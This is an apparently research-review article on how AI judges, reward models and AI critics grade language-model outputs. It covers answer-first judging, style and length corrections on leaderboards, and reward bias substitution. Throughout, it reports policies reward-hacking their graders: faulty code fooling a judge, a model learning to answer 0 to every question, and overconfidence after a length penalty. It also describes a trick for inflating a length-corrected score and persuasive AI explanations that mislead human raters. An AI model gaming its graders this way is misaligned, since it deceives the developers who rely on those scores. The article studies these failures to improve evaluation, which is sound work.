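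This formula must use the judge's accuracy on the questions the policy gets wrong, which may be harder than average. Suppose a judge is wrong on 7% of all questions and the policy on 20%. If all the judge's errors are on questions the policy also gets wrong, the bound on the false-positive rate is 35%, not 7%. The bound also fails if the judge copies the candidate answer when writing its own, so it is safer to hide the candidate until the judge has answered.

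Committing to an answer first may not explain all of the benefit, because judges that answer first can also get more tokens for reasoning. In the Gemma experiment, the ordinary judge could write only 256 tokens, while the answer-first judge was a different model, Qwen3-4B, with reasoning switched on and a limit of 2,048 tokens. Zhou describes the instructions in the main comparison as differing only in whether the judge commits first, but a judge limited to 256 tokens has little space to solve the problem, even if instructed to.

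Lack of space cannot be the whole explanation, though. In a test on programming problems, Zhou gave the ordinary judges up to 12,288 tokens, and they still accepted many faulty programs.

### When the judge cannot solve the task

The programming test involved no training. A small model wrote 16 programs for each of 120 problems, and a judge picked the one it rated highest. With a 1.7-billion-parameter judge, the judge-truth gap for the chosen programs was 59 points. When this judge had to commit to its own solution first, the gap rose to 64 points, because most of its solutions were wrong. Committing first reduced the gap for an 8-billion-parameter judge from 38 to 23 points, but a 14-billion-parameter judge did no better than that. A gap of 23 points is still far above the near-zero gap on school mathematics.

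A judge that cannot solve the task also rejects correct answers. If an answer-first judge gets 60% of questions right, a policy that always answers correctly earns a reward on only 60% of them, while a policy that reproduces the judge's answers, including its mistakes, earns a reward every time. Training would then pull a policy that had become more accurate than its judge back towards the judge's errors. Kim and colleagues found the equivalent problem in evaluation, where grading models by agreement with a judge model's own answers overrated models less accurate than the judge and underrated more accurate ones.

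In *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, Gozel (2026) observed both the benefit and the harm with much larger models. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote 96 versions of a short Python function over twelve rounds, building each new round on the two best versions from the previous one. Half of a function's score came from visible tests and half from Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge. Hidden tests measured whether the function was correct.

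One task was to merge intervals of numbers that overlap or touch. 90 of the 96 functions in one run and 93 of the 96 in another scored highly but failed the hidden tests. The winning function merged the interval from 1 to 2 with the one from 3 to 4, which do not touch, and the judge cited the faulty line as a reason to give full marks. When the judge had to write its own solution first, no faulty function scored highly in either run.

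On a second task, reading durations from text, the remedy increased the number of high-scoring faulty functions from 37 and 41 to 50 and 75. The judge's own solution accepted malformed input and scored two-thirds on the hidden tests. In one run, the functions ended with exactly the same score.

Gozel, who is founding a company that assesses automated graders, proposes an easy precaution, which is to have the judge solve the tasks beforehand and check its solutions. This seems sensible, but the results support it less clearly than Gozel suggests. Opus 4.8 solved the interval task in only one of three attempts, so the complete success there may have depended on the judge happening to write a correct solution when the run began. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 solved it all three times, and faulty functions rarely fooled it even when it did not answer first. With only four small tasks, two of which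 the policy solved from the start, the study can show that both outcomes occur but not how common they are.

Few developers seem to use this remedy. Gozel examined 24 ready-made judge configurations in popular evaluation software and found none that required the judge to commit to its own answer before seeing the candidate answer. Nine included an instruction to reason step by step with the candidate answer already visible, which is close to the instruction that failed in Zhou's test.

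The method can also fail if the policy influences the answer it has to match. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025), a model earned a reward for agreeing with the most common of its own answers. After an initial improvement, the reward jumped and accuracy collapsed. In a similar experiment in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model was asked how much sucrose a solution needs. It correctly worked out 68.4 grams, then gave its final answer as 0. It had learned to answer 0 to every question, because identical answers always agree. An answer-first judge should therefore be a model that the training does not change.

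### Tasks without a single right answer

Matching is easy when the answer is one number. But two good essays or summaries may share almost no sentences, so the judge has no definite answer to commit to. Zhou leaves such tasks to future work and suggests that judges could commit to a list of criteria or to tests that a program must pass.

Even a good reference answer can make a judge's criticisms less accurate. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) asked judges to find errors in news summaries. When the judges could see the original article, a larger share of the errors they reported were real. Also showing them a correct summary by someone else removed 82% of that improvement, perhaps because they treated harmless differences between the two summaries as mistakes. A reference did help on questions with a single answer.

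Some parts of longer tasks do have one right value, and a separate model can supply the reference for those. *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied judges that check each value in the requests agents send to software, such as a car-rental service. In one test, when the text containing the correct value was hidden from them, four judges scored a correct value above a wrong one only 40% to 49% of the time, worse than guessing. Another model read the full record, without seeing the proposed value, and wrote down what the value should be and where it came from. Given this note, the judges ranked the values correctly more than 98% of the time.

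However, the judges also followed bad references. When they could see a wrong value but not the correct one, they tended to prefer the wrong one. The model that writes a separate reference therefore has to be right about the task, and the policy must not be able to influence it. Where no such model exists, developers need a way for a weaker judge to recognise errors it could not find alone. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* adds a critic for this purpose.

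### Judges that find the answer and then overrule it

A judge with tools can check a policy's work without solving the whole task. But a correct finding does not help if the judge disregards it, as the two Claude judges often did when Brown and colleagues told them an expert had reached the opposite verdict. Under Zhou's rule the judge cannot disregard its finding, because the comparison with its committed answer determines the verdict.

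Sometimes a judge invented a reason to agree with the expert. One confirmed that all nine files were in the right folders, then failed the work anyway, arguing that the official check would look in a different folder. Even a remark from someone who admitted to having only skimmed the work reversed an average of 11% of correct verdicts.

Being a better judge did not make a model more resistant to contradiction. Without notes, Claude Opus 4.7 was the most accurate of the four judges, with 76.3% of its verdicts correct. When a note contradicted each of its correct verdicts, its accuracy fell to 47.0%, the lowest of the four. Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell only from 74.7% to 66.8%. Both models reversed their verdicts slightly more often when their investigations were longer, perhaps only because difficult cases take longer and leave more room for doubt.

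For training, reversals in the policy's favour matter most. Notes claiming success overturned 5% to 36% of correct rejections, depending on the set of tasks. Notes claiming failure were more effective on four of the five sets. These notes were in the judge's instructions, so a policy that could only insert claims of success into its own record would probably gain less.

In about a third of the cases where a note led a judge to correct a mistaken verdict, the note had prompted a useful check that the judge had skipped. Hiding all such notes would therefore lose some sound corrections. A judge could instead record its verdict before reading the note, and change it only if a new check turned up evidence against that verdict. Brown and colleagues did not test this.

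## Separating content from style in scores, and where the pressure goes

Answer-first judging works only if the judge can solve the task. For other tasks, developers often keep their existing grader and try to remove the effect of style from its scores. They first need to know how large that effect is.

### A two-by-two test

The four-answer test from the medical example, which uses plain and polished versions of the correct answer and the wrong one, can measure it. This table gives invented rates at which a grader accepts each version.

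| | Plain | Polished | Effect of polish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 80% | 94% | +14 points |
| Wrong | 20% | 50% | +30 points |
| Effect of correctness | +60 points | +44 points | |

Correctness affects this grader's acceptance rate more than polish does, raising it by an average of 52 points compared with 22. But polish still raises the grader's false-positive rate from 20% to 50%.

The pattern is simpler in odds. Polish multiplies the odds of acceptance by four, from 1:4 to 1:1 for wrong answers and from 4:1 to 16:1 for correct ones. Correctness multiplies them by 16, whatever the style. On a logarithmic scale, which the Bradley–Terry formula uses, the two effects add, with polish contributing 1.4 and correctness 2.8. If the effects really do add, a developer can subtract the effect of polish and leave the effect of correctness intact.

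RM-Bench, a 2025 test of reward models, comes close to this design. It pairs a better answer with a worse one and varies which has the more attractive length and formatting. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) reports that the top-ranked reward model on RM-Bench picked the better answer 89.0% of the time when that answer had the more attractive style, 74.7% when the styles matched, and 46.6% when the worse answer had the more attractive style. The model's average score of 70.1% doesn't show these differences. Treating the first and last figures as Bradley–Terry probabilities gives an effect of 0.98 for quality and 1.11 for style, so style counted for slightly more. Together, these effects predict 73% for matched pairs, close to the actual figure, which suggests that they are roughly additive.

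The test needs an answer key, so it can show how a grader errs but cannot correct verdicts on questions where nobody knows the answer. It also needs versions that differ only in style. Bharadwaj and colleagues used edited pairs that varied in style but not in correctness, and even some of those edits changed the content.

### Style control on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, has millions of votes between pairs of answers but no answer key, so it estimates the effect of style from the votes themselves. The method first appeared in LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024). Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add a style term to the Bradley–Terry formula:

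P(A beats B) = σ(β_A − β_B + γ·z)

Here β is the strength of each model, z lists the differences in style between the two answers, and γ gives the weight of each difference. The style features are length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, the difference is

z = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens (0.33) than between answers of 500 and 520 (0.02). A logistic regression on all the votes estimates β and γ together, and the leaderboard then ranks models by β alone.

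Suppose, with invented numbers, that γ for length is 1 and model A's answers are always three times as long as model B's, so z is 0.5. If A wins 60% of the votes, its log-odds are about 0.41. Subtracting the 0.5 due to length leaves −0.09, so A would win about 48% of the votes if the answers were equally long.

When Li and colleagues applied the method to real votes in 2024, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length mattered most, and formatting had much smaller effects.

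*Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, later extended Arena's method by adding emoji counts and emotional tone to the list of features. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), Arena made the plain formula the default for its search leaderboard in August 2025, because style affected votes on search answers differently. In May 2026 it added two terms to the fit for votes it had started to collect during ordinary chats. One corrects for an advantage of the answer on the left, and the other for an advantage of models from the same company as the one that wrote the earlier replies. Arena still maintains style-controlled data for text, and a maintainer added a missing 2026 model after a user, andreferretti, reported it in *Text style control is out of sync*. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing leaderboard that also has a style-control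 step.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, applied a similar correction to an AI judge. AlpacaEval has GPT-4 Turbo compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. The researchers fitted its verdicts with

P(model beats baseline) = σ(model term + φ × tanh(d) + instruction term)

Here d is the difference in length divided by its standard deviation, and φ is the weight of length for that model. The tanh function flattens out, so very large differences count for little more than large ones. The instruction term accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. To get the corrected win rate, the researchers set the length term to zero and average the predictions over all 805 instructions.

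They tested the correction by asking models to be concise or verbose. Compared with its own standard answers, the baseline model won 22.9% of the time when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. After the correction, these rates were 41.9% and 51.6%. The correction is only partial. Lamparth and colleagues cite Yuan and colleagues (2025), who found that changing only the length requested from one model moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

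The correction also raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. This is only weak evidence that the correction favours correct answers, because Arena had no style control at the time and its voters also liked long answers. It does suggest that the judge's bias toward long answers had distorted AlpacaEval's ranking more than the voters' bias had distorted Arena's, perhaps because some developers had tuned their models to the judge.

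A length correction lets someone inflate a model's score by cutting off its bad answers after a few characters and leaving its best ones alone. The regression would then attribute the losses to shortness and predict many more wins at equal length. When Dubois and colleagues tried this with GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% but the corrected one was 25.9%. They added a mild penalty on large values of the length coefficient φ, which hardly affected the scores of models that hadn't been manipulated and reduced the corrected rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the raw rate.

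### Why a control also removes merit

Regressions that control for style do not include a term for correctness, so they can attribute its effect to style. In the earlier example of graders who cared only about correctness, the polished answer won 74% of the time because it was usually the correct one. Correct answers can also be longer, since working through a problem adds length. A regression that includes length but not correctness would then estimate an effect of 1.05 for length, even though no voter cares about length.

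Suppose one model's answers are always longer than a rival's, and are the correct ones in 80% of the pairs where only one answer is correct. It wins 74% of the votes on those pairs. After the control subtracts 1.05 from its log-odds, the two models score the same, even though the first is right four times as often in those pairs. A two-by-two test on the same voters would find no effect of length, because it compares long and short answers that are equally correct.

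Li and colleagues acknowledge this problem and give the example of step-by-step explanations, which can make an answer both longer and better. Arena has the same reservation about its correction for tone, since positive answers may also be better.

Lamparth and colleagues describe what can happen when developers try to separate content from style in a reward model's training data. Singhal and colleagues (2024) balanced the data so that longer answers no longer won more often. On the WebGPT dataset, the reward model's accuracy at predicting people's choices fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, where guessing gives 50%. Either the model had relied mostly on length, or the balancing also removed other useful information. Bu and colleagues (2025) used the same method on the same dataset and lost only 3.2 points, so the size of the drop in accuracy is uncertain.

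Dubois and colleagues state that their method assumes the goal is to compare models as if their answers were equally long. This is reasonable if the extra length is padding, but if an answer is longer because it includes a proof, the method discards part of what the grader should reward.

### Separate outputs for quality and length

Another approach builds the separation into the reward model. ODIN (2024) trained a reward model with two outputs, called heads, on the usual preference labels and the length of each answer. The two heads together predict people's choices, while extra training terms push the length head to follow length and the quality head to be uncorrelated with it. Developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the quality head alone.

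According to Lamparth and colleagues, this reduced the quality head's correlation with length to near zero on held-out data, and the resulting policies scored better than ordinary ones at the same length. Later attempts to reproduce the benefit were less successful. In Bu and colleagues' version, an AI judge preferred the ODIN policy in 28% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 31%. But they compared the two after equal training, when ODIN's answers were shorter (206 tokens against 261), so the result does not directly contradict the original. Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) found that ODIN lowered a policy's length-controlled win rate from 19.0% to 12.2%. Their ODIN policy also did worse than the model it started from, which suggests that the training may simply have failed.

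Bu and colleagues' own method keeps the length head and learns how much weight to give it for each prompt, so answers can still be rewarded for detail when the prompt asks for it. The judge preferred their policy to the ordinary one by 37% to 28%, although its answers were shorter. This seems better than discarding length entirely, but the evidence is a single training run. Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead fit a curve relating reward to length, so the correction can differ between short and long answers. They report higher length-controlled win rates and shorter answers in all seven of their settings.

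None of these results shows whether the heads separate truth from persuasion. The quality head learns from anything that influences people's choices and is uncorrelated with length, which can include a confident tone or an invented quotation. The method, like adding counterexamples to the training data, removes only the features its designers name.

### Rubrics

A rubric replaces a single overall judgment with a list of criteria for each prompt. An AI verifier marks which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is their weighted total. This should make it harder for a good general impression to raise the score, but a policy can still learn to get individual criteria marked as met when they aren't.

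Mahmoud and colleagues (2026) trained a policy this way with a weak verifier, and a panel of stronger judges checked the criteria that the verifier newly credited. Lamparth and colleagues report that the panel rejected 39% of these early in training and 65% later. The verifier accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, merely implied something they were supposed to state, or mentioned a related topic.

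Criteria that require something to be present made up 90.2% of the rubrics' weight, and longer answers met more of them. Judges who did not see the rubrics rated the trained policy about one point more complete than the original model on a seven-point scale, but less factually correct and worse overall. These results come from a single run and rely on AI judges throughout. They are still a reason to be wary of rubrics that mostly reward inclusion, because a false statement can meet such criteria as easily as a true one.

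### A length penalty that made a policy overconfident

Lamparth and colleagues argue that removing one bias from a reward can push the policy towards another, an effect they call reward bias substitution. The policy still gets reward for other features that the reward model wrongly scores highly, and the correction may make that reward easier to get.

Their main experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, against a widely used open reward model. For each prompt the policy wrote four answers, and the training algorithm, GRPO, favoured those that scored above the group's average. The researchers subtracted a penalty for length:

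corrected reward = reward − λ × (tokens / 100)

They used penalties of λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four runs each, and then tested the policies on other questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and TriviaQA, where the model must answer trivia questions in its own words. For each TriviaQA answer, the model also stated how likely the answer was to be correct.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
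|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on MMLU | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a correct answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

The penalty shortened the answers as intended, but with the stronger penalty, accuracy on open questions fell by 15 points and stated confidence predicted correctness less well. A developer who checked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes. Training without the penalty caused neither, so the penalty must be responsible.

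The policy's confidence exceeded its accuracy by 24 points without the penalty and by 43 points with the stronger penalty. Of the extra 19 points, 15 came from lower accuracy and 4 from higher confidence.

The researchers argue that a policy that drops its caveats avoids some of the penalty, because hedging takes up words, and gains reward, because reward models tend to score confident answers higher. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test whether the reward for confidence drove the change. It also leaves most of the harm unexplained, because removing a caveat from a trivia answer does not make the answer wrong. They did not measure whether the policy refused more questions, which could also have lowered its accuracy, though they think this unlikely.

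The size of the effect is uncertain too. The 95% interval for accuracy with the stronger penalty runs from 29% to 52%, and the changes in accuracy and confidence with the weaker penalty could be due to chance. The experiment used one small policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Tests of sycophancy, in which a user challenges a correct answer, found no clear change.

Other evidence makes substitution more plausible. Wang and colleagues (2026) found ten features that the same reward model rewarded but a stronger judge disfavoured, including invented supporting details and a made-up quotation from a named official. A policy that can no longer gain by writing more could still gain from these. Miao and colleagues (2025) trained other policies with a length penalty and found that they became too cautious rather than overconfident, and refused too much. They showed this with examples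 but did not measure it against an unpenalised policy. If both findings hold, it will be hard to predict which behaviours will replace added length.

### Why a fixed set of answers cannot settle it

Developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of answers. They might check that its scores no longer rise with length and that it still ranks good answers above bad ones. Lamparth and colleagues prove that such tests cannot show whether the correction removed a bias or just moved it elsewhere.

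In a simplified version of their argument, the reward is the sum of an answer's length, confidence and correctness, but only correctness has real value. The correction removes length, leaving confidence plus correctness. In the starting model's answers, each feature is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and confidence is unrelated to correctness.

The best policy, π_ref × e^(r/β), raises a feature's average if the reward includes that feature or something correlated with it. If length and correctness have a correlation of ρ in the starting model's answers, the original reward raises average correctness by (1 + ρ)/β and the corrected reward raises it by 1/β, so the correction changes it by −ρ/β. The same formula gives the change in average confidence, with ρ replaced by the correlation between length and confidence.

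The table applies this to four starting models, with β = 1 and every non-zero correlation set to 0.5 or −0.5.

| Longer answers from the starting model tend to be | Change in confidence | Change in correctness | Result of the correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less correct | 0 | +0.5 | The bias is gone |
| Less correct and less confident | +0.5 | +0.5 | A gain, with a new bias |
| More correct and less confident | +0.5 | −0.5 | Harmful substitution |
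| More correct | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

All four rows use the same reward model, correction and test answers, so every score a developer could calculate from the test is also the same, even if an expert has marked each answer for correctness. The outcomes differ because the starting models differ, and the test contains no information about those models.

In the paper's own example, unlike in this table, longer answers are more confident, so confidence falls once length no longer earns a reward. Lamparth and colleagues still classify this as substitution, because they define it to include any change in another unwanted feature. That definition seems too broad, since a fall in unjustified confidence is welcome.

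The proof also has a limit, which the paper notes. If the test answers come from the starting model and β is known, a developer can estimate how the trained policy will behave by weighting each answer by e^(r/β). The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes. Standard benchmarks do not allow this method, because they use the same answers for every starting model.

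Tests that only check rankings also miss changes in the scale of the rewards. Halving every reward leaves the ranking unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling β. A correction that shrinks the scores can therefore change the policy's behaviour without changing the reward model's measured accuracy.

### A correction that passed its test

Lamparth and colleagues found a similar gap in a published correction by Huang and colleagues (2025), which fits a smooth curve of reward against length and subtracts it from the reward. Lamparth's team applied the correction to five reward models, then used each one to pick the best of 64 answers to every prompt.

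The correction nearly eliminated the correlation between reward and length across all answers, reducing its average from 0.32 to 0.04. But the reward model chooses between answers to the same prompt, so the correlation within each prompt matters more, and its average size rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. After the correction, the four newer reward models tended to score shorter answers higher on general instructions and longer answers higher on school mathematics. One of them chose a correct answer to 67.9% of the mathematics problems, down from 71.5%.

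Most of the effects were small. On general instructions, the corrected choices won 48% to 51% of length-controlled comparisons with the uncorrected ones. With a second correction, which removes a direction linked to length from the reward model's internal activations, the choices won 51% to 54% for four of the reward models and 46% for the fifth. Lamparth and Fein helped develop the second method and tested the first at only one setting, so the comparison between the two is less informative than the gap between the first method's two correlations.

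### The survey of 30 methods

The researchers also examined 30 published works on correcting biases in preference training. None reported enough to show that its correction had removed a bias without overcorrecting or creating a new one.

- Five showed a drop in a measure of true quality in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from Lamparth and colleagues' own tests, and the original papers had reported gains.
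- Twelve reported that the trained policy improved, but did not measure enough other features to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of a policy's answers.

Twelve of the methods have evidence of a real improvement, so missing this standard does not mean that most of them fail. Nobody had set the standard when they were published. A few tracked something else, usually length or refusals, but none measured the trained policy's confidence, an obvious feature to check after penalising length. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena do test trained policies, but their rankings would not reveal a change in confidence either.

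### What to measure on the trained policy

To find out what a correction did, developers need to train two policies from the same starting model, one with the original reward and one with the corrected reward, and compare them on correctness and on features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. If full training is too expensive, developers can approximate it by picking the best of many sampled answers. The measure of correctness has to be independent of the reward, because a judge with the same criteria would make the same mistakes.

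They advise repeating the comparison with at least two unrelated starting models, since the outcome can depend on which one is used. They also advise reporting how much the correction changed the spread of the scores, so that readers can tell whether it changed the strength of training.

If correctness falls, applying only part of the correction can show why. If subtracting half of the length effect improves the policy but subtracting all of it does harm, the full correction was too strong and a weaker one is enough. If no amount helps, the correction is probably removing something useful, such as the space needed to explain an answer.

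Their own experiment still lacks a test of whether the reward model gives higher scores to more confident answers of the same length to the same prompt. A positive result would support their explanation of the rise in confidence, but not of the loss of accuracy.

Even a full set of measurements covers only the features someone thought to include, and averages can hide changes that cancel out. The recommended list also leaves out persuasiveness itself, so developers would still need a test like Wen and colleagues', in which people judge both policies' wrong answers to the same questions.

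## Explanations and critiques written by AI to help a grader

In AI-assisted evaluation, a grader reads a helper model's comments on an answer, such as an explanation or a list of flaws, before giving a verdict. The comments may help the grader notice errors they would otherwise miss, which correcting the grader's scores does not do. But the grader may also accept a bad criticism or a bad defence because it sounds convincing. The training signal then reflects the helper's persuasiveness as well as the policy's. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that human raters might always defer to an assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation, which could cancel the benefit of involving a person.

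### Critiques that find real flaws and invent others

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to criticise summaries. Labelers then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight model-written critiques. For summaries written by a model, the critiques raised the share in which labelers found a flaw from 54% to 78% and lowered the average quality rating from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

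Those figures don't show that the labelers judged better, because, as the researchers point out, misleading critiques could have produced the same figures if they led labelers to fault good summaries. The researchers therefore also had people write summaries with a deliberate, hard-to-spot flaw and record what it was. Labelers found the planted flaw 27% of the time without critiques and 45% of the time with them.

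The people who had planted the flaws also judged whether each criticism was valid. The share of valid criticisms hardly changed (73% without help, 71% with it), but labelers with help made more criticisms overall. The number of valid criticisms per summary rose from 0.62 to 0.96, which implies that invalid ones rose from roughly 0.23 to 0.39. A grader who deducts points for every criticism would therefore catch more bad answers but mark down more good ones.

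*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) found a similar trade-off in computer code. Contractors inserted bugs into programs and recorded each one. CriticGPT, a critic built on GPT-4, caught substantially more of these bugs than human reviewers, who had a median of five years' experience with Python and took about 50 minutes per program. On naturally occurring bugs, people preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. Critiques that made more claims were more likely to catch the bug, but also more likely to include an imaginary one. When reviewers edited CriticGPT's drafts, their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and contained fewer invented problems.

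The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a grader had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem and another grader read its critique, that grader substantially lowered the answer's rating 24% of the time. Graders who rechecked "flawless" answers without critiques did so only 6% of the time. Some of this difference comes from the critic selecting answers that were more likely to be flawed. Some may also come from persuasion, because these answers had no planted flaws to check the critiques against.

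McAleese and colleagues did not train a policy on the improved labels. They warn that critics may remove some human biases but add consistent new ones. This could be serious if one critic helps every grader, because its mistakes would recur throughout the labels.

### Explanations that are convincingly wrong

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 crowd-workers to decide whether claims were true. The claims came from a collection that people had written to fool fact-checkers. Some workers had no help, some read ten passages from Wikipedia, and some read a short explanation, including a verdict, that ChatGPT had written from the same passages.

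| Help | Accuracy overall | When ChatGPT's verdict was right | When it was wrong | Minutes per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59% | 61% | 49% | – |
| Passages | 73% | 79% | 54% | 2.53 |
| Explanation | 74% | 87% | 35% | 1.01 |

ChatGPT's explanations saved time and overall seemed as helpful as passages, but when an explanation was wrong, its readers did worse than people with no help, siding with it 65% of the time. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the passages, even where the quotation or reasoning was wrong.

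Explanations and passages tied in overall accuracy, but this result depends on how often ChatGPT was right, which was 78% of the time. Readers were 8 points more accurate with an explanation than with passages when the explanation was right, and 19 points less accurate when it was wrong. Assuming readers kept trusting explanations to the same extent, they would be more accurate with explanations than with passages only if the model were right more than 19/27 of the time, or about 70%. The model is probably less reliable than its average on the questions where developers most need a grader's judgement.

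Si and colleagues tried two remedies. One was to show ChatGPT's arguments for and against the claim side by side, and the other was to show the passages along with the explanation. Both made people less likely to follow a wrong explanation, but neither made them more accurate overall than the passages alone did.

### Verdicts, reasoning and evidence

The explanations in that experiment combined a verdict with reasons, so the experiment could not show whether the verdict or the reasons misled people. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, showed different groups of raters different parts of an AI assistant's output. The assistant checked sentences from Gemini's answers by searching the web, selecting quotations, reasoning about them and giving a verdict with a confidence score. The researchers concentrated on 280 sentences where the assistant's confidence was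 low, since a developer could leave the rest to the AI.

Raters without help were right 69.3% of the time. Those who saw only the search results and selected quotations were right 73.3% of the time, and no other form of help produced a clear gain. Quotations raised accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% where the assistant's verdict, which these raters did not see, was right, and did no detectable harm where it was wrong (64.0% against 61.5% without help). Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdict raised accuracy to 86% where the verdict was right, but raters did significantly worse than unaided raters where it was wrong, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

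The advantage of quotations is plausible, but the evidence for it is modest. The p-value was 0.023, for the best of nine forms of help. In a later round, when unaided raters had become much more accurate with practice, quotations no longer helped, and showing the full output with its verdict and confidence made raters less accurate.

People may also stop checking once they have an explanation. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 208 people saw an AI system's verdicts on factual claims and could click to read the two documents behind each one. People without an explanation opened all the documents 83% of the time, compared with 55% to 57% for those with one. But people relied on wrong verdicts 36% of the time on average, and explanations made no detectable difference to that rate.

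This does not contradict Jain and colleagues' result, because everyone in Warren and colleagues' study saw the verdict and its confidence score, so the comparison tests only what an explanation adds to a verdict. Some participants also did not judge the documents purely on their evidence. Because the researchers had removed the names of the sources, these participants guessed at the sources' reliability from the style of the text and trusted documents that contained statistics.

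### A critic for a weaker judge

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested whether a critic helps when the grader is an AI judge weaker than the policy. One model, the proposer, solves a problem. In the baseline, a form of consultancy, it then argues for its answer before the judge. In the other condition, a second copy of the model acts as critic. It reads the answer and exchanges speeches with the proposer. The critic is free to agree or disagree with the answer, unlike in debates where each side must defend an assigned position. In both conditions, the judge sees the whole problem and decides whether the answer is correct.

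The problems were 976 programming tasks, which hidden tests graded, and 120 puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, where the solver must infer a rule from example grids and apply it exactly. The researchers scored the judges by macro-F1. For each of the two classes, correct and wrong answers, F1 is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two. It penalises a judge that gives nearly everything the same verdict. If 70% of answers are correct, a judge that accepts them all has 70% accuracy but a macro-F1 of only 0.41.

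| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Change in macro-F1 with a critic | Wrong answers accepted, as a share of all verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | +14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | +14.0 | 18.3% → 8.3% |
| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | +15.7 | 27.7% → 18.5% |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | +1.4 | 13.5% → 13.5% |
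| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | −0.2 | 13.3% → 14.9% |

The critic helped on the first three pairings and had no detectable effect on the other two. Ordinary error rates fell by 7 to 11 points on the first three and by about 1 point on the others, mostly because judges accepted fewer wrong answers. In the first pairing, about 26% of the proposer's answers were wrong, and the judge accepted roughly 61% of those without the critic and 33% with it.

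The Opus pairing also shows what a one-sided defence does. The paper's error counts for 119 puzzles give these approximate acceptance rates:

| What the judge read | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 65% | 41% |
| The answer and the proposer's defence | 96% | 70% |
| The answer and both sides' speeches | 99% | 47% |

The defence raised the judge's acceptance of both correct and wrong answers by about 30 percentage points, so the judge became hardly better at telling correct answers from wrong ones. Its overall error rate still fell, from 37% to 30%, because most of the answers were correct. Adding the critic reversed most of the rise in acceptance of wrong answers without making the judge reject more correct ones.

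### When the critic helped

Elasky and colleagues propose two conditions for a critic to help a judge. The critic must be better at classifying answers as correct or wrong than the judge is when it sees the answer alone. The judge must also treat the critique as a claim to check rather than as testimony to summarise.

Meeting the first condition depends on the critic's advantage over the judge. Models are often better at checking answers than at producing them, but that is not enough. It was true of the proposer's model in all five pairings, including the two where the critic did not help. In those two, the critic classified answers about as well as the judge already did, so even a judge that used the critic's opinion perfectly had little to gain.

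A follow-up test supports this explanation. When the researchers replaced the judge in the first pairing with the 122-billion-parameter model that had served as proposer and critic, the benefit of the critic fell from 14.0 points to 3.3. It fell because the stronger judge did better without a critic than the original judge had, not because judging with a critic had become worse.

For the second condition, the researchers had Claude Opus review samples of the judges' correct verdicts and record whether the judge had worked through the answer itself. With a critic present, judges in the three successful pairings did so at least 91% of the time. The rate fell from 82% with the proposer alone to 31% with a critic in the gpt-oss pairing, and from 67% to 53% in the smaller Qwen pairing.

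Two programming problems show the difference. One asks for a tree with a given number of points, n, and a given total of subtree sizes. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, but the proposed program rejected only totals below n. Without a critic, the judge reran the examples from the problem statement, found no fault and accepted the program. When a critic pointed out the correct minimum, the judge derived it again, ran the program on an impossible total that neither model had tested, and rejected the program.

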